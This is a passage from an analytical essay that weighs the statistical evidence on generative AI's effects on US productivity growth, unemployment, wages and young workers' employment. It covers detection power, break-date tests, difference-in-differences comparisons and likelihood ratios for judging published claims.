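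But the same measure was already 2.3% at the end of 2024. The near-doubling comes from comparing one year with the average of a weak decade, and the rate changed little during the year in which AI's benefits supposedly began to appear. The four year-on-year rates for 2025 average about 2.25%, roughly the growth in the yearly average. Successive year-on-year rates also overlap, so their steady rise from 2.0% to 2.5% during 2025 is weaker evidence of a trend than the same rise across four non-overlapping readings would be.

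Bick and colleagues made a more cautious comparison in November 2025. Productivity had grown by 2.16% a year from the fourth quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2025, against 1.43% a year in 2015–2019, a difference that adds up to about 1.9% over two and a half years. Separately, they put workers' reported time savings into a standard model of production and calculated that generative AI might have raised productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release. They also found that industries with larger time savings had grown faster, but they did not claim that AI was the cause.

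The size of any acceleration depends on the baseline. Current growth of 2.4% is about one percentage point above the baselines used by Brynjolfsson and by Bick and colleagues, but only 0.2 points above the average since 1947.

### Objections from CSIS and The Economist

In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, accepts that productivity growth rose but disputes the cause. It compares productivity growth of 1.3% a year in 2013–2019 with 2.4% since 2022. Between the two periods, annual growth in labour input fell by about 1.3 percentage points, while output growth barely changed. The think tank argues that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, in case demand recovered quickly, and later let their workforces shrink.

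A technology that lets firms produce the same output with fewer people would leave the same pattern. CSIS replies that capital growth also slowed, which is hard to reconcile with heavy investment in labour-saving technology unless the statistics miss a great deal of intangible capital. It also contrasts the present with 1995–2000, when output growth rose to about 5% a year from a norm of 3%. The latest quarter looks more like the 1990s, since output grew quickly and hours were flat, but it is only one quarter. Firms can release their surplus workers only once, so this explanation will be much harder to defend if productivity is still growing at 2.4% a year in 2028.

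CSIS also cites the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's measure of total factor productivity, which is adjusted for how hard firms work their existing staff and equipment. It grew by just 0.07% over the four quarters to early 2026. That is some evidence against a technology boom, but the series is noisy and four quarters are too few to establish its trend. If it varies about as much as labour productivity, the standard error of a trend estimated from four quarters is around 1.5 percentage points.

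The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* estimated productivity growth in 2025 at 1.9%, using GDP and total hours, and found nothing unusual about the year. Output growth has exceeded employment growth by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950. The article suggests that tighter immigration policy also raised average productivity by removing workers from low-productivity industries. Average productivity can rise this way without any worker becoming more productive. For example, if 1% of hours disappear and those hours were half as productive as average, average productivity rises by about 0.5%.

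The article also quotes an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. This is a good reason not to attribute GDP growth to the use of AI. It is a weaker objection to the productivity figures, because building data centres adds to hours worked as well as to output.

Carollo and colleagues judge that most of the increase in growth came before generative AI, which supports the sceptics. The Kansas City Fed finds that productivity was above its pre-pandemic trend before late 2022 and has risen further above it since. AI could have added to the earlier acceleration, but an analyst would have to measure its effect against growth that was already high.

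### How long an acceleration takes to detect

Quarterly productivity growth varies widely even when its long-run average stays the same. If annualised quarterly rates are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n quarters has a standard error of σ/√n. If σ is 3 percentage points, the average of 15 quarters has a standard error of 3/√15, or about 0.8 points.

For 80% power, the true acceleration, δ, must be 2.8 times the standard error, so the number of quarters needed is

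n = (2.8·σ/δ)²

For an acceleration of 1 percentage point a year with σ at 3, n is about 71 quarters, so data collected from the start of 2023 would be sufficient in 2040.

The figure of 3 points for the standard deviation of quarterly growth is close to the measured value. In Glaser and colleagues' data, the standard deviation was 2.42 points in the first estimates and 2.90 after five years of revisions. The revised figure is the better one to use because first estimates rest partly on projections and are too smooth. With the revised figure, the standard error for 15 quarters is 0.75 points, and detecting a one-point acceleration would take 66 quarters, compared with 46 if the standard deviation were 2.42.

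| True acceleration, points a year | Chance of detecting it in 15 quarters | Quarters needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 1,055 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 264 |
| 1 | 27% | 66 |
| 2 | 76% | 17 |

These figures are optimistic, because they treat the earlier growth rate as known exactly. It is an average too, and the standard error of the difference between two averages is

SE = σ·√(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

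where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of quarters before and after. The 2007–2019 baseline contains 48 quarters, so the standard error rises to 0.86. The baseline alone contributes 0.42 points, and 2.8 times that is 1.17. With this baseline, no amount of waiting would give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point acceleration. A longer baseline would be more precise, but it would mix periods with different trends.

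If growth since ChatGPT's release has averaged 2.4%, the acceleration from 1.5% is 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.8 to 2.6. That range includes both no change and a boom larger than that of the 1990s.

The same arithmetic applies to Bick and colleagues' comparison. Even if the baseline were known perfectly, the standard error over ten quarters would be 0.92 points a year, or 2.3 points over the full two and a half years. The interval around their 1.9% therefore runs from about −2.6% to 6.4%. That range includes their modelled effect of 1.3%, but also zero and 5%, so the agreement between the comparison and the model adds almost nothing to the evidence from time savings.

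Autocorrelation changes these figures in either direction. If each quarter's growth has a correlation of ρ with the previous quarter's, the number of quarters needed changes by a factor of about

(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

With ρ at 0.2, the requirement for a one-point acceleration rises from 66 quarters to 99. With ρ at −0.2, it falls to 44.

ρ could plausibly be positive or negative. When demand jumps, firms first meet it with the staff they have, so productivity rises and then falls back as they hire. A measurement error that raises one quarter's output also raises that quarter's growth and lowers the next quarter's. Both effects make ρ negative. But growth can also stay high or low for a decade, which produces small positive correlations over many quarters and makes a long average less reliable than the simple formula implies.

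For the ten quarters to the third quarter of 2026, using figures published at different dates, the autocorrelation is about −0.04 and the standard deviation is 2.1, which would cut the requirement to 35 quarters if that were the true value. But with only ten values, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.8, and the true autocorrelation could be well above or below zero.

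### Break dates chosen from the data

These calculations assume that the analyst chose the date before seeing the data. Published comparisons start at different dates, although the release of ChatGPT is a natural choice. The Kansas City Fed highlights growth from the third quarter of 2022, Bick and colleagues start in the fourth quarter, and Brynjolfsson's harvest phase begins in 2025. An analyst who tries several dates and keeps the most impressive result has run several tests, so calculations for a single test don't apply.

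A break test accounts for the search over dates. The analyst compares average growth before and after every possible date, squares each t-statistic to get a Wald statistic, and reports the largest, called the sup-Wald statistic. Donald Andrews worked out its distribution in 1993. For a change in one coefficient, with dates in the first and last 15% of the record excluded, the 5% threshold is about 8.7 (a t-statistic of nearly 3), compared with 3.84 (a t-statistic of 1.96) when the date is fixed in advance. Applying the fixed-date threshold to the largest statistic would give false positives in roughly 40% of long records with no break.

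The stricter threshold also reduces statistical power. Replacing 1.96 with 2.95 in the detection formula raises the number of quarters needed to detect a one-point acceleration from 66 to as many as 120.

With data from 2005 to the third quarter of 2026, the excluded last 15% of the record is 13 quarters, so the test does not cover break dates after mid-2023. It could not detect a harvest phase that began in 2025, however strong. Testing for a break in 2025 would require either a shorter excluded period, which raises the threshold, or several more years of data.

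*The Digital-Energy Recomposition of the Kitchin Cycle* (2026), an exploratory study of investment cycles, first assumed an "AI era" starting in 2021, then estimated break dates from the data. The correlation between US investment in information technology and GDP changed most in mid-2014, with a sup-Wald statistic of 9.69. For Irish data centres' electricity use and GDP, the estimated date was exactly the start of 2021, but the statistic was only 2.68, far from significant. The largest of many chance fluctuations can fall on the expected date. For US semiconductor production, the statistic was 12.66, at mid-2020, when the pandemic is an obvious alternative explanation.

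### How the 1990s acceleration came to light

US productivity growth rose from about 1.5% a year to nearly 3% in the second half of the 1990s. Economists now date the acceleration to about 1995, but most did not recognise it then. Rochelle Edge, Thomas Laubach and John Williams later examined forecasts published at the time and found that estimates of long-run productivity growth did not rise much until about 1999.

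That delay of about four years is plausible because, even with a known baseline, a 1.5-point acceleration over 16 quarters has an expected t-statistic of about 2. An economist relying on the aggregate series alone would therefore have had roughly an even chance of finding it significant. If an equally large acceleration began with ChatGPT, economists would be expected to recognize it around 2027. A one-point acceleration should take longer.

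*Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient* (Bove, 2026) reports that in May 2026 San Francisco Fed researchers drew a parallel between recent US productivity data and the 1990s. From about mid-1996, labour productivity accelerated faster than total factor productivity, and the full benefits appeared in the data several years later. The two measures have recently diverged in the same way. The researchers conclude only that the US may be in the early stages of a boom if the present mirrors the 1990s. One earlier boom is not enough to show how often such a divergence precedes a boom. CSIS adds that hours worked were rising in 1987–1995, before the computer boom, but have been falling recently.

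### Claims that AI has had no effect

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote in February 2026 that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". The Economist also called AI's effect largely invisible in macroeconomic data. These statements are reasonable descriptions of the data, but they are weak evidence that AI has had no effect.

Suppose growth since ChatGPT's release had been exactly 1.5% a year, the same as in 2007–2019. The estimated acceleration would be zero, with a 95% interval of about ±1.7 percentage points. AI could still have added a point to annual growth, with the gain offset by something else or hidden by chance variation. Narrowing the interval to ±0.25 points would take about 129 years of quarterly data, even if the baseline growth rate were known exactly.

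The Economist multiplies the increase in hours spent using AI by the gains found in experiments and estimates that AI added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth over the past year, a figure it considers almost certainly too generous. An effect of that size would have a 6% to 10% chance of being statistically significant in 15 quarters of data, compared with 5% if there were no effect. The lack of a visible effect is therefore only very weak evidence that the true effect is zero rather than 0.5 points.

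The aggregate data do exclude very large effects. Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, quotes Furman contrasting his forecast that productivity growth will rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% with the 10% a year that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Growth near 10% would have been obvious within a few quarters, and it has not appeared, so claims made in 2023 that it would arrive by 2025 were wrong.

Surveys of firms provide more direct evidence. The Economist cites a study by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues in which nine out of ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity. This result does not depend on a short time series, and it makes a large general effect unlikely at the time of the survey, though a modest one is still possible. If the remaining tenth of firms produce a tenth of output and became 5% more productive, national productivity would rise by 0.5%. That matches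 Furman's estimate that AI may have added about half a point in total since 2019, and he also thinks that perhaps a tenth of firms have learned to use it well. The Decoder notes that many managers may be unable to measure a small gain in office work because they have no reliable baseline.

CSIS makes the stronger claim that its comparison of industries rules out effects large enough to move whole industries by 2024, though it accepts that its results allow for effects within firms. An insignificant coefficient doesn't support this claim unless its confidence interval excludes effects of that size. Even then, the claim would cover only AI as firms used it in 2024.

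### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson argues that the data look weak because gains from a major technology arrive late. Firms have to redesign work, train staff and develop new products before they benefit from it. National accounts include the hours spent on this work but miss much of what it produces, because they do not count a better-organised office as output. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later, in a J-shaped curve.

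Suppose 100 employees produce 100 units a year. For two years, ten of them work on introducing AI and the rest produce 90 units, so measured output per worker falls by 10%. In the third year, all 100 work in production again and make 110 units. The lasting gain is 10%, but measured productivity rises by 22% that year because output goes from 90 to 110 units. The J-curve implies that official figures understate progress during the investment phase and overstate it during the harvest phase. If Brynjolfsson is right that the harvest phase began in 2025, part of the productivity growth since then is a recovery of output lost during the investment phase.

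Productivity gains from earlier technologies came after a delay. The Economist notes that factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned their floor plans decades later, and that personal computers were common for years before productivity accelerated. Furman describes a similar delay today, in which some firms have hired people to explore AI but have nothing to sell from it yet, so their productivity has fallen. Bove describes an Atlanta Fed survey of about 750 executives, who perceived larger gains than the researchers could measure from revenue and similar indicators. The researchers attributed the gap to output that had yet to arrive, but it would also appear if executives overestimated their gains.

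The weakness of the J-curve argument is that it can fit almost any result. An economist can attribute falling productivity to investment, flat productivity to the bottom of the curve, and rising productivity to the returns on that investment. Slok commented that there may be a J-curve for AI, or "Maybe not". Productivity data can support the theory only if some possible results would count against it.

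Heavy uncounted investment should have caused a dip in measured growth before 2025, but growth over the four quarters of 2024 was 2.3%, well above the 2007–2019 average. This is only moderate evidence against a large dip, because something else may have raised growth at the same time. The standard errors above are also too large to rule out a small dip.

If the J-curve theory is right, there should also be evidence of the investment outside the productivity figures. Firms should be spending heavily on training, consultants and redesigning work, and the estimated value of that effort should be large enough to explain the missing output. If surveys found that most firms had bought chatbot subscriptions without reorganising anything, there would be little investment to raise productivity later. Firms that reorganised early should also see gains before other firms do. Brynjolfsson says he has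 found a small group of "power users" who automate whole processes with AI agents. If such firms were no more productive than similar firms five years after reorganising, that would be strong evidence against the J-curve.

Making a dated forecast is another way to test whether the theory is wrong. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes a bet in which Brynjolfsson predicted, well before the data were available, that productivity growth would average 1.8% a year in the 2020s. He is likely to win. Productivity grew 2.3% a year through the third quarter of 2026, so he would lose only if growth averaged less than about 0.8% a year for the rest of the decade.

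But 1.8% is below the average since 1947, and much of the growth that put him ahead came before generative AI was in wide use, so he could win even if AI had contributed nothing. A more demanding forecast would name the industries that have reorganised most around AI and predict how much more their productivity will have grown by 2030 than that of other industries.

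## Comparisons across industries, occupations and workers

Many researchers compare changes in groups with more and less AI exposure over the same period, so that shocks common to all groups cancel out. Economists call this design difference-in-differences.

Suppose yᵢₜ is employment in occupation i at date t:

yᵢₜ = aᵢ + dₜ + b·Eᵢ·Dₜ + eᵢₜ

Here aᵢ and dₜ are occupation and date effects, like the country and period effects in the panel studies. Eᵢ is AI exposure, and D is again 0 before the release of ChatGPT and 1 afterwards. Subtracting the earlier value from the later one gives

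Δyᵢ = Δd + b·Eᵢ + Δeᵢ

The occupation effect has dropped out, and the common shock, Δd, changes the regression line's intercept but not its slope, which is b.

A shock that hit exposed occupations harder changes the slope of the line relating AI exposure to employment change. Suppose occupations hired 5% more people than usual during the pandemic for every 10 points of exposure, and firms later reversed half of the extra hiring. Employment would then fall by about 2.5% for every 10 points of exposure, even if nobody used AI.

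The comparison also misses any effect that AI had on all occupations equally, because that effect is part of Δd. A slope of zero therefore means only that exposed occupations did no worse than the others, not that AI had no effect.

### Three correlations from the St. Louis Fed

Economists at or working with the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis have published two simple comparisons of this kind, one of them across industries. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* found that the time workers reported saving with generative AI ranged from 0.6% of hours in leisure, accommodation and other services to 2.6% in information services. In November 2025, Bick and colleagues compared each industry's time savings with its productivity growth relative to its pre-pandemic trend. For each additional percentage point of time savings, growth was 2.7 points higher on average,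 as Tsipursky reports, and the correlation was 0.32.

The other comparison covers occupations. Ozkan and Sullivan (2025), in *Is AI Contributing to Rising Unemployment?*, looked at the change in unemployment since 2022. It had a correlation of 0.47 with AI exposure and 0.57 with actual adoption, according to a summary of their post, AllMind AI's *Is AI Contributing to Rising Unemployment?*

The test for a correlation across groups is the same as for one across years, except that the sample size is the number of groups instead of the number of years. Standard US statistics divide the economy into 20 industry sectors and civilian jobs into 22 major occupation groups. The p-values below assume that the two analyses used these divisions.

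| Comparison | Correlation | Independent groups needed at the 5% level | p-value with 20 industries or 22 occupations | p-value with half as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time savings and productivity growth | 0.32 | About 38 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| AI exposure and unemployment | 0.47 | 18 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| AI adoption and unemployment | 0.57 | 13 | 0.006 | 0.07 |

The industry correlation is weak evidence even before we consider confounders. With 20 industries, the 95% interval for the slope of 2.7 runs from about −1.3 to 6.7. Saving 1% of working hours should raise output per hour by about 1% if workers use the saved time just as productively, so the interval includes both the expected slope of 1 and a slope of zero. If the true slope is near 2.7, time savings alone can't explain it, and something else probably distinguishes the industries that use AI most.

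The two occupation correlations are significant if the 22 groups are independent, but related occupations tend to have similar exposure to AI and to be affected by the same economic shocks. A slump in corporate spending hurts managers, accountants and designers together, and all of them are more exposed to AI than roofers are. If the 22 occupations fall into families of four, with correlations within each family of 0.8 for exposure and 0.5 for unemployment, they are equivalent to about 10 independent occupations, according to the earlier formula for correlated countries applied within each family. The last column of the table is then more relevant, and neither correlation is significant there.

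### Results without the computer industry

A single unusual group can account for much of a correlation across 22 groups. Pringle (2025), in *The professions trying to get ahead with AI are those most likely*, reports that computer and mathematical occupations were at the extreme end of Ozkan and Sullivan's chart. A little under 80% of these workers had adopted AI, and their unemployment rate had risen by 1.2 percentage points.

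If one group lies zₓ standard deviations from the average on one measure and zᵧ on the other, removing it changes the correlation from r to

r′ = [r − zₓzᵧ/(n − 1)] / √{[1 − zₓ²/(n − 1)]·[1 − zᵧ²/(n − 1)]}

If computing is 2.5 standard deviations above average in adoption and 2 above average in the rise in unemployment, dropping it would lower the correlation from 0.57 to 0.44, which is only just significant with 21 groups. If computing is also 2.5 standard deviations above average in exposure, dropping it would lower the correlation with exposure from 0.47 to 0.31, which is not significant. These distances are illustrative but plausible for a group at the edge of the chart.

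Computing also had a confounder, because technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Pringle notes that Meta shrank its head count by 22% in its 2023 "year of efficiency". Ozkan and Sullivan were cautious about the cause, writing in a passage that CFO Dive quotes that "we may be witnessing the early stages of AI-driven job displacement".

Research on information technology ran into a similar problem. In 2014 Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and three co-authors asked whether US manufacturing industries that invested heavily in IT had raised their productivity faster than others. Much of the apparent relation came from the industries that make computers, where measured productivity rose rapidly because official price indexes count a faster chip as more output. Among industries that only used computers, the evidence of faster productivity growth was limited, depended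 on the measure, and disappeared after the late 1990s. Where productivity did rise, it was because output fell but employment fell faster.

An industry average can mix the effects of making a technology with the effects of using it. In the St. Louis Fed's survey, information services had both the highest time savings and the largest share of hours spent using AI, at 14%. AI developers' own sales may account for some of the information sector's growth, so recalculating the correlation of 0.32 without that sector would be a useful check.

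### An opposite result for unemployment

In *AI and Jobs*, Eckhardt and Goldschlag found the reverse of Ozkan and Sullivan's pattern. Writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, they sorted occupations into fifths by AI exposure. Between 2022 and early 2025, the unemployment rate rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.94 points in the least exposed. Workers in the most exposed fifth were no more likely than before to leave the labour force or switch to a less exposed occupation.

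The choice of exposure score explains part of the disagreement. Eckhardt and Goldschlag's main score dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and rates occupations by the human abilities they require. Genetic counsellors and financial examiners are near the top, and dancers are near the bottom. Another score, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, rates each task separately:

β = (N₁ + 0.5·N₂)/N

N₁ is the number of tasks in the occupation that would take half as long with a language model alone, N₂ is the number that would also need other software or image tools, and N is the total number of tasks. With this score, the unemployment rate of the most exposed workers rose by about 0.2 percentage points relative to everyone else's. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found a rise of 0.3 points with a similar score and no detectable difference with the other three they tried. An economist could therefore report a small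 effect or none, depending on which of the five reasonable scores they chose.

The smaller rise in unemployment among the most exposed fifth of workers, 0.30 points against 0.94 in the least exposed fifth, is also weak evidence that AI did no harm. The most exposed workers are better educated, and a slowdown usually raises unemployment less among educated workers. Suppose the slowdown alone would have added 0.94 points in the least exposed fifth and 0.10 in the most exposed. AI could then have added another 0.20 points in the most exposed fifth, and its workers would still appear to have done better. Eckhardt and Goldschlag acknowledge the difference in education and say that no analysis using these scores can establish the cause.

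Another problem with measuring unemployment by occupation is that the official survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, as Atkinson and Yamco point out in *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*. A computer science graduate who worked in a café and can't find a programming job counts as an unemployed café worker. If AI mainly reduces the hiring of beginners, much of its effect won't show up in the unemployment rate for programmers.

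Atkinson and Yamco, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found that the share of workers aged 20 to 24 in the third of jobs most exposed to AI fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. Fewer young people were moving straight into these jobs from outside the labour force, while layoffs had not increased. Even if everyone missing from these jobs had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would be only about 0.1 percentage points higher. Atkinson and Yamco warn that education or something else related to AI exposure could explain the decline.

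### Pay premiums for AI skills, computers and pencils

PwC's *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills* (2026), based on more than a billion job advertisements, puts the average wage premium for AI skills at 62%. This is a comparison between jobs at one time, so it lacks the protection of a before-and-after difference. If A is 1 for workers with AI skills and 0 for others, and s stands for everything else that affects pay, then

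ln(wage)ᵢ = a + b·Aᵢ + sᵢ

The measured premium is b plus the average difference in s between the two groups. A job that requires machine-learning experience will often also require a strong mathematical background, and may be at a richer company in a more expensive city. Unless the comparison controls for these differences, they account for part of the 62%.

Some of the wage premium for AI skills may be a real return to scarce skills. PwC reports that jobs requiring AI skills grew by 69%, compared with 9% for the whole job market, and employers often have to pay more when demand exceeds supply. But high pay for specialists is weak evidence that an accountant would earn more if she learned to use a chatbot.

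Economists had a similar argument about computers. In 1993 Alan Krueger found that Americans who used a computer at work earned roughly 10% to 15% more than comparable workers who did not, and he interpreted much of this as a return to computer use. In 1997 John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke found a similar premium in Germany. They also found premiums of over 10% for using pens or pencils and for working sitting down. It is implausible that using a pencil raises pay by that much. Well-paid people tend to have desk jobs, which could also explain the computer premium.

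The pencil result shows that Krueger's method would find a large premium even for a tool with no effect on pay. Computer skills may still have been valuable, but we can't use the method to measure how much of the computer premium was real.

Following the same workers over time is a better method. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed Danish occupations in late 2024 and linked 25,000 responses to monthly government records of pay and hours. Compared with similar workers who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to, users earned about 9% more if their employers encouraged use and about 4% more if not. Both premiums existed before ChatGPT.

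To remove such differences, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated a separate gap for each month:

yᵢₜ = aᵢ + βₜ·Aᵢ + controls + eᵢₜ

The worker effect, aᵢ, accounts for everything permanent about a person, including ability. βₜ is set to zero in November 2022, so its other values show how the pay gap between users and non-users differed from the gap in that month. If chatbots raised pay, βₜ should be flat before that month and rise after it. The earlier values serve as the pre-trend check, because a gap that was already widening would probably have continued to widen without chatbots.

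In the Danish data, users' pay was already growing slightly faster than non-users' pay. After adjusting for that trend, Humlum and Vestergaard found an average effect close to zero and ruled out effects above 2%. Their monthly estimates, which don't make this adjustment, rule out effects above 3%. Daily users and people who reported saving over an hour a day also saw no gain in pay.

This narrow interval is much better evidence for a small effect than an insignificant coefficient in a short national series. It is still consistent with a modest gain in productivity. American users report that generative AI saves them 5.4% of their working hours, according to Tsipursky. If Danish users saved as much and a third of the gain reached their pay, earnings would rise by 1.8%, which is just inside the interval. Adjusting for earlier trends could also remove part of an effect that grew gradually.

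The same records did show that by December 2024, chatbot users had increased their hours in their latest occupation by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users, which means they had switched occupations more often. Chatbots may have helped them switch, or people who had just switched may have found chatbots especially useful. Either way, the method could detect a change of that size.

### Payroll records of young workers

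The best-known evidence that AI has reduced employment comes from data held by the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at the same firms, most recently up to June 2026. They find no widespread job losses. Since November 2022, employment has grown by about 6% overall and by 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

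Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall on the same measure was 15%. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The first two versions of the study had headline figures of 13% and 16%, but those came from a different method that adjusted for changes at each firm, so they do not form a series with the latest headline figure of 19%.

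This study covers hundreds of occupations instead of 22. In a regression across 608 of them, young workers' employment fell by 17.9 percentage points in the most exposed fifth relative to the least exposed. The standard error was 3.6, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The estimate also hardly changes when computer occupations are left out, so they are not responsible for it.

Over 44 months, 608 occupations supply almost 27,000 rows, but the months of any one occupation are far from independent. Clustered standard errors allow for this by adding up each occupation's errors before squaring them:

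var(b) = Σᵢ(Σₜ x̃ᵢₜ·eᵢₜ)² / (ΣᵢΣₜ x̃ᵢₜ²)²

Here x̃ is the explanatory variable after removing the fixed effects. If an occupation's errors mostly have the same sign, the inner sum is large and so is the standard error. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand, Esther Duflo and Sendhil Mullainathan showed how much this matters by testing the effect of made-up state laws on women's wages. Without a correction, they found a significant effect in up to 45% of trials.

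Brynjolfsson and colleagues cluster their monthly estimates by occupation, and their main regression uses only one change per occupation. Clustering by about 90 broader job families, which allows related occupations to share shocks, made little difference. Clustering needs many groups, so it would work poorly for a comparison of 20 industries. It also addresses only the precision of an estimate, so a confounder that affected young people in all exposed jobs would still bias the result, even if the standard error were small.

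The pre-trend check is less reassuring. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed fifth, rose by 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell back to its old level by November 2022. It has since fallen by about another 17 points. The decline was roughly 5 points a year both before and after ChatGPT's release, so it did not clearly speed up after the release.

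Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that if the decline were only the end of a pandemic boom, it should have stopped when employment returned to its old level. This is a good argument against that explanation, but it is less effective against a slower change that began in 2020 and continued, such as the spread of remote work. Adjusting for remote work reduces the estimate only to 15.2 points, but researchers cannot adjust for slow changes they have not identified.

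Even finding no significant pre-trend would leave some doubt. Suppose employment in exposed occupations was falling behind by 2 points a year for reasons unrelated to AI, and a two-year comparison before the release had a standard error of 3.6 points. The test would detect this trend only about one time in five. If the trend continued until June 2026, it would produce a spurious effect of 7 points.

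Adjusting for education changes the result most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the estimated fall halves to 9.1 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 19.5 to a rise of 1.3. For firms they could follow only from 2021, the estimated fall is 5.9 points and not significant. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt new graduates' prospects. But AI might also do the most harm to work that people learn from textbooks, and adjusting for education would then remove part of AI's effect. The data can't easily separate these explanations, because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the fifth least exposed to AI.

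Young workers' employment fell by about 10 points for each additional standard deviation in the share of AI use that automates tasks, but did not fall significantly where AI mostly assists people. Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern. However, the main usage data date from early 2025, more than two years after the decline began, so they may partly reflect how firms had already reorganised the work.

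The ADP sample may not represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was −13.2 points in ADP's records but only −2.2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, with an interval from −5.5 to 1.1. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services and differ most for education, health and public administration. Part of the difference may come from a change in the survey's population weights. ADP's sample also over-represents large, established firms. If young programmers moved to start-ups outside the sample, their employment would appear to fall even though they had only changed employers.

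Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their results are descriptive and do not estimate what AI caused. I read them as strong evidence that something changed for young people in exposed jobs at these firms, and as moderate evidence that AI contributed to the change.

### Whether the firms that use AI hire fewer young people

If AI is reducing entry-level jobs, one might expect the losses to appear at firms that have adopted it. Exposure scores can't show whether this is so, because a programmer gets the same score at a firm that bans chatbots as at one that requires them. ADP's records don't identify the firms, so researchers can't match them to outside data on adoption.

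Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career employment in Denmark had fallen in several occupations exposed to AI, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Their confidence interval excludes a difference of more than a third of a percentage point in young workers' share of employment. Because about 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use, Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that adoption could explain at most 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 percentage points, of a national decline of about 0.6 points.

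That upper limit assumes that AI had no effect at the other workplaces. But 41% of workers had used a chatbot for work even where employers offered no encouragement, training or official chatbot, compared with 76% where employers only encouraged use. The comparison is therefore between higher and lower use. If the effect on young workers' jobs were proportional to the share of workers using chatbots, a 35-point difference in use could produce a gap of 0.33 points between workplaces, and average use of around 56% could produce a national decline of about 0.5 points. This is the extreme end of the interval, and the central estimate remains close to zero, but the data do not rule out a decline larger than 0.14.

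Firms may also stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to do the work later, whether or not they have adopted it. This would affect both groups of workplaces and cancel out of the comparison. Humlum and Vestergaard discuss this problem and argue that spillovers are probably small, partly because 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their pay. That is useful evidence about people who have jobs, but not about graduates whom nobody hired, since the survey covered only workers.

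The Danish records also end in December 2024, while the gap in the American payroll data has continued to widen since then. Repeating the Danish comparison with records for 2025 and 2026 would show whether firms that have adopted AI have begun to hire fewer young people.

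## How much a published claim should change a reader's mind

Most readers cannot rerun a regression or obtain payroll records, but they can still judge how much a published result should change their view of AI's effect by considering how often the same result would appear if AI had no effect.

### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio (LR) compares two probabilities:

LR = P(finding, if AI has the claimed effect) / P(finding, if AI has no effect)

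By Bayes' theorem, a reader should multiply the odds she gave the claim beforehand by this ratio:

odds after = odds before × LR

Two invented examples show how much the ratio can vary. In the first, a study reports a correlation of 0.9 between AI patents and GDP over 15 years. Suppose the probability of this result is 0.6 if patents raise GDP and 0.5 if they do not, which gives a ratio of 1.2. The 0.5 is realistic because the expected correlation between two unrelated drifting series can easily be 0.88 over that period. In the second, an economist names a group of industries in advance and correctly forecasts that their productivity will grow two percentage points a year faster than in other industries. Suppose the probability of this result is 0.8 if AI has the claimed effect and 0.05 if it has none, which gives a ratio of 16.

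| Finding | Probability if effect | Probability if no effect | LR | Reader who began at 50% | Reader who began at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.9 between rising series | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 55% | 23% |
| Forecast fixed in advance comes true | 0.8 | 0.05 | 16 | 94% | 80% |

How much a significant result should change a reader's mind depends on the ratio of its probability if there is an effect to its probability if there is none. Statistical significance concerns only the second probability, which is 0.05 in a valid 5% test. The first is the study's power. The ratio is therefore 16 for a study with 80% power, but only 3.6 at the 18% power typical of economics. If the researcher ran 14 independent tests and would have reported any significant result, the probability of having one to report when there is no effect rises to 0.51, so the ratio cannot exceed 2.

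The same arithmetic applies to claims that AI has had no effect. A test on fifteen quarters of data has a 27% chance of detecting a one-point acceleration in productivity. An insignificant result therefore has a probability of 0.73 if the acceleration is real and 0.95 if it is not, a ratio of 0.77. A reader who thought the acceleration was 50% likely should lower that only to 43%.

For an estimate b with a known standard error (SE) and roughly normal errors, the ratio for a claimed effect of size B is

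LR = exp{[b² − (b − B)²] / (2·SE²)}

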